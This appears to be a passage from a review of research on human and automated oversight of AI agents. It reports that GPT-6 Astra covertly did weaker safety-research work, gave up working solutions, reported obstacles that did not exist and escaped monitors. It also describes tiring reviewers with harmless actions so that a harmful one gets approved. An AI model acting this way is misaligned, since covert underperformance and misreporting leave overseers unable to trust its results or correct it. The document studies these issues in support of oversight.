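If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Naito therefore recommends slowing the growth itself, by limiting how much work each person can submit or by charging for long submissions according to features anyone can count, such as pages and patent claims. The recommendation is aimed at institutions that must accept work from anybody. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025,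 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting tools.

The calculation assumes that capacity stays fixed after the increase. If AI reviewers let capacity grow as fast as the load, the shortage may never occur. Naito replies that an AI reviewer can also be wrong, so a person who signs off on its verdict certifies something no person has reviewed. This objection is strong where the law holds a person responsible, but weaker where a team has measured how many faults the AI reviewer catches and can accept the ones it misses.

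The condition also applies only when a team must review everything. A team that falls far behind can still estimate its failure rate from a random sample.

### When more escalation makes things worse

Overloaded reviewers may keep approving work without reading it. Turan simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block. An AI model scored each action for risk, and those above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

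max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is now the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer catches everything. Each further review lowers the chance by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent.

With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64 per cent of actions to the reviewer and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent when every action went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 per cent of actions and let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 per cent under full review.

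An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to tire the reviewer when a cautious guard escalated 88 per cent of them. The reviewer then approved the harmful action 40 per cent of the time. With a guard that escalated 26 per cent, tiring the reviewer took about 100 harmless actions.

Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers. The finding that escalating more can reduce safety follows from that curve, so the simulation cannot show that people behave this way.

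Anthropic has published data that partly test the assumption. Users of Claude Code approved 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act. That rate could be consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users also rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they were willing to refuse when a decision seemed worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

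Anthropic ran a more informative, controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Turan also assumed a decline, but even the fresh testers did worse than Turan's exhausted reviewer, who catches 20 per cent.

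A decline of this size could make sending every command to the reviewer worse than sending only the riskiest. Suppose an agent proposes 500 commands, and the reviewer catches 17 per cent of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. If all 500 go to the reviewer and the dangerous ones are spread evenly, the reviewer catches about 6 per cent of them. Sending only the 50 riskiest catches more if they include more than about 36 per cent of the dangerous commands. Both policies still miss most of the dangerous commands.

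Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 per cent figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since its automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

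Reviewers may also get worse over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who hand their work to AI lose the practice they need to recognise its mistakes. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and making agents pause at important decisions. They also warn that inattentive approvals could feed back into model training and reinforce the problem. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation and from tasks such as essay writing, so it gives no rate of decline for people who review agents.

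### Covert underperformance at OpenAI

Even an attentive reviewer would find some faults hard to recognise. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it give up on solutions that worked and describe obstacles that did not exist.

OpenAI compared Astra's results on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as research into making models more capable, and about 10 per cent when they were described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did about equally well under both descriptions.

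Astra failed most items under either description, so one more failure would not have looked suspicious. The pattern became clear only when results under the two descriptions were compared. If the items were independent, a tester would need about 490 items under each description for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, possibly because monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning. In September 2026 the news site Transformer reported that Astra depended less on such reasoning than earlier models, and that it mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could also hide the gap in a matched comparison, so the true gap may be larger than 6 points.

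The cause is still unclear. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the weaker work was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. For someone relying on the results, though, the model's reason for doing weaker work matters less than its failure to disclose it. Researchers know the work is not done if the model openly refuses, but if it quietly does the work badly, they may conclude that a good idea does not work.

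### Measures of the oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed ways for AI companies to track whether oversight is keeping up with automated research. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They treat oversight capacity, meaning the people, expertise and tools available, as a separate quantity, because a company may leave some capacity unused to save time or money.

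Five of their 14 measures bear most directly on the gap.

| Measure | What it tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Capacity | A model told to sabotage may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Researchers' time spent reviewing AI work | Oversight achieved | Time does not show how closely they read |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Oversight needed and achieved | Staff may understate the AI's part |
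| Defect rate of AI work, by level of review | The gap itself | Someone has to find the defects |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight needed | Models may avoid detection |

The defect rate is the most useful of these and, according to Chan and colleagues, takes companies the most effort to collect. It is also easy to misread, because if reviewers spend their time on the riskiest changes, the reviewed changes may contain more defects than the unreviewed ones, making review look harmful. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which changes get a closer review.

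Astra's behaviour shows a weakness in using incident counts to judge how much oversight a system needs. A company that relied on its monitors would have recorded few incidents, and the low count would have suggested that Astra needed little oversight.

### Faults that nobody counts

Every field measure of failure depends on somebody noticing the failures. Naito points out that reviewers who check V outputs find V·p·d faults and miss V·p·(1 − d), where p is the raw error rate and d is the detection rate, and that only the faults they find enter the records.

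Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 5 per cent are faulty, and catches 80 per cent of the faults. It finds 40 and misses 10. Later the volume doubles and the error rate halves, so there are still 50 faults, but the reviewers are rushed and faults are rarer, so they catch only 40 per cent. They find 20 and miss 30. The share of outputs the team records as faulty has fallen from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, while the number of missed faults has tripled.

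Some missed faults are discovered later, but often slowly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe AI insurance agents whose developers learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Developers don't learn of a mistake this way unless someone traces the loss or delay back to the agent.

A full record of what an agent did helps only if someone uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on question sets with known answers. The original error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are rough because an AI model read the runs and had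 high confidence in fewer than half of its assessments.

Reviewers can also get the cause of a failure wrong. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who first labelled these runs mostly blamed a different agent. Because the questions had known answers, they could tell that the runs had failed. In ordinary use, reviewers could mistake a plausible answer of this kind for a success.

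A team can try to estimate how many faults it missed by having two checkers examine the same outputs. If one finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and they have *m* in common, the total number of faults is about *a* × *b* / *m*. This works only if the checkers miss faults independently.

The estimate can be far off, as it was in Anthropic's experiment, which had 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 143, the automatic check caught 937, and 137 were on both lists. From these counts, the formula gives a total of 978, which implies that both checks missed 35 commands, when they actually missed 110. The estimate was too low because the testers were less likely to catch the commands that the automatic check missed. They caught only 6 of those 116, or 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the commands.
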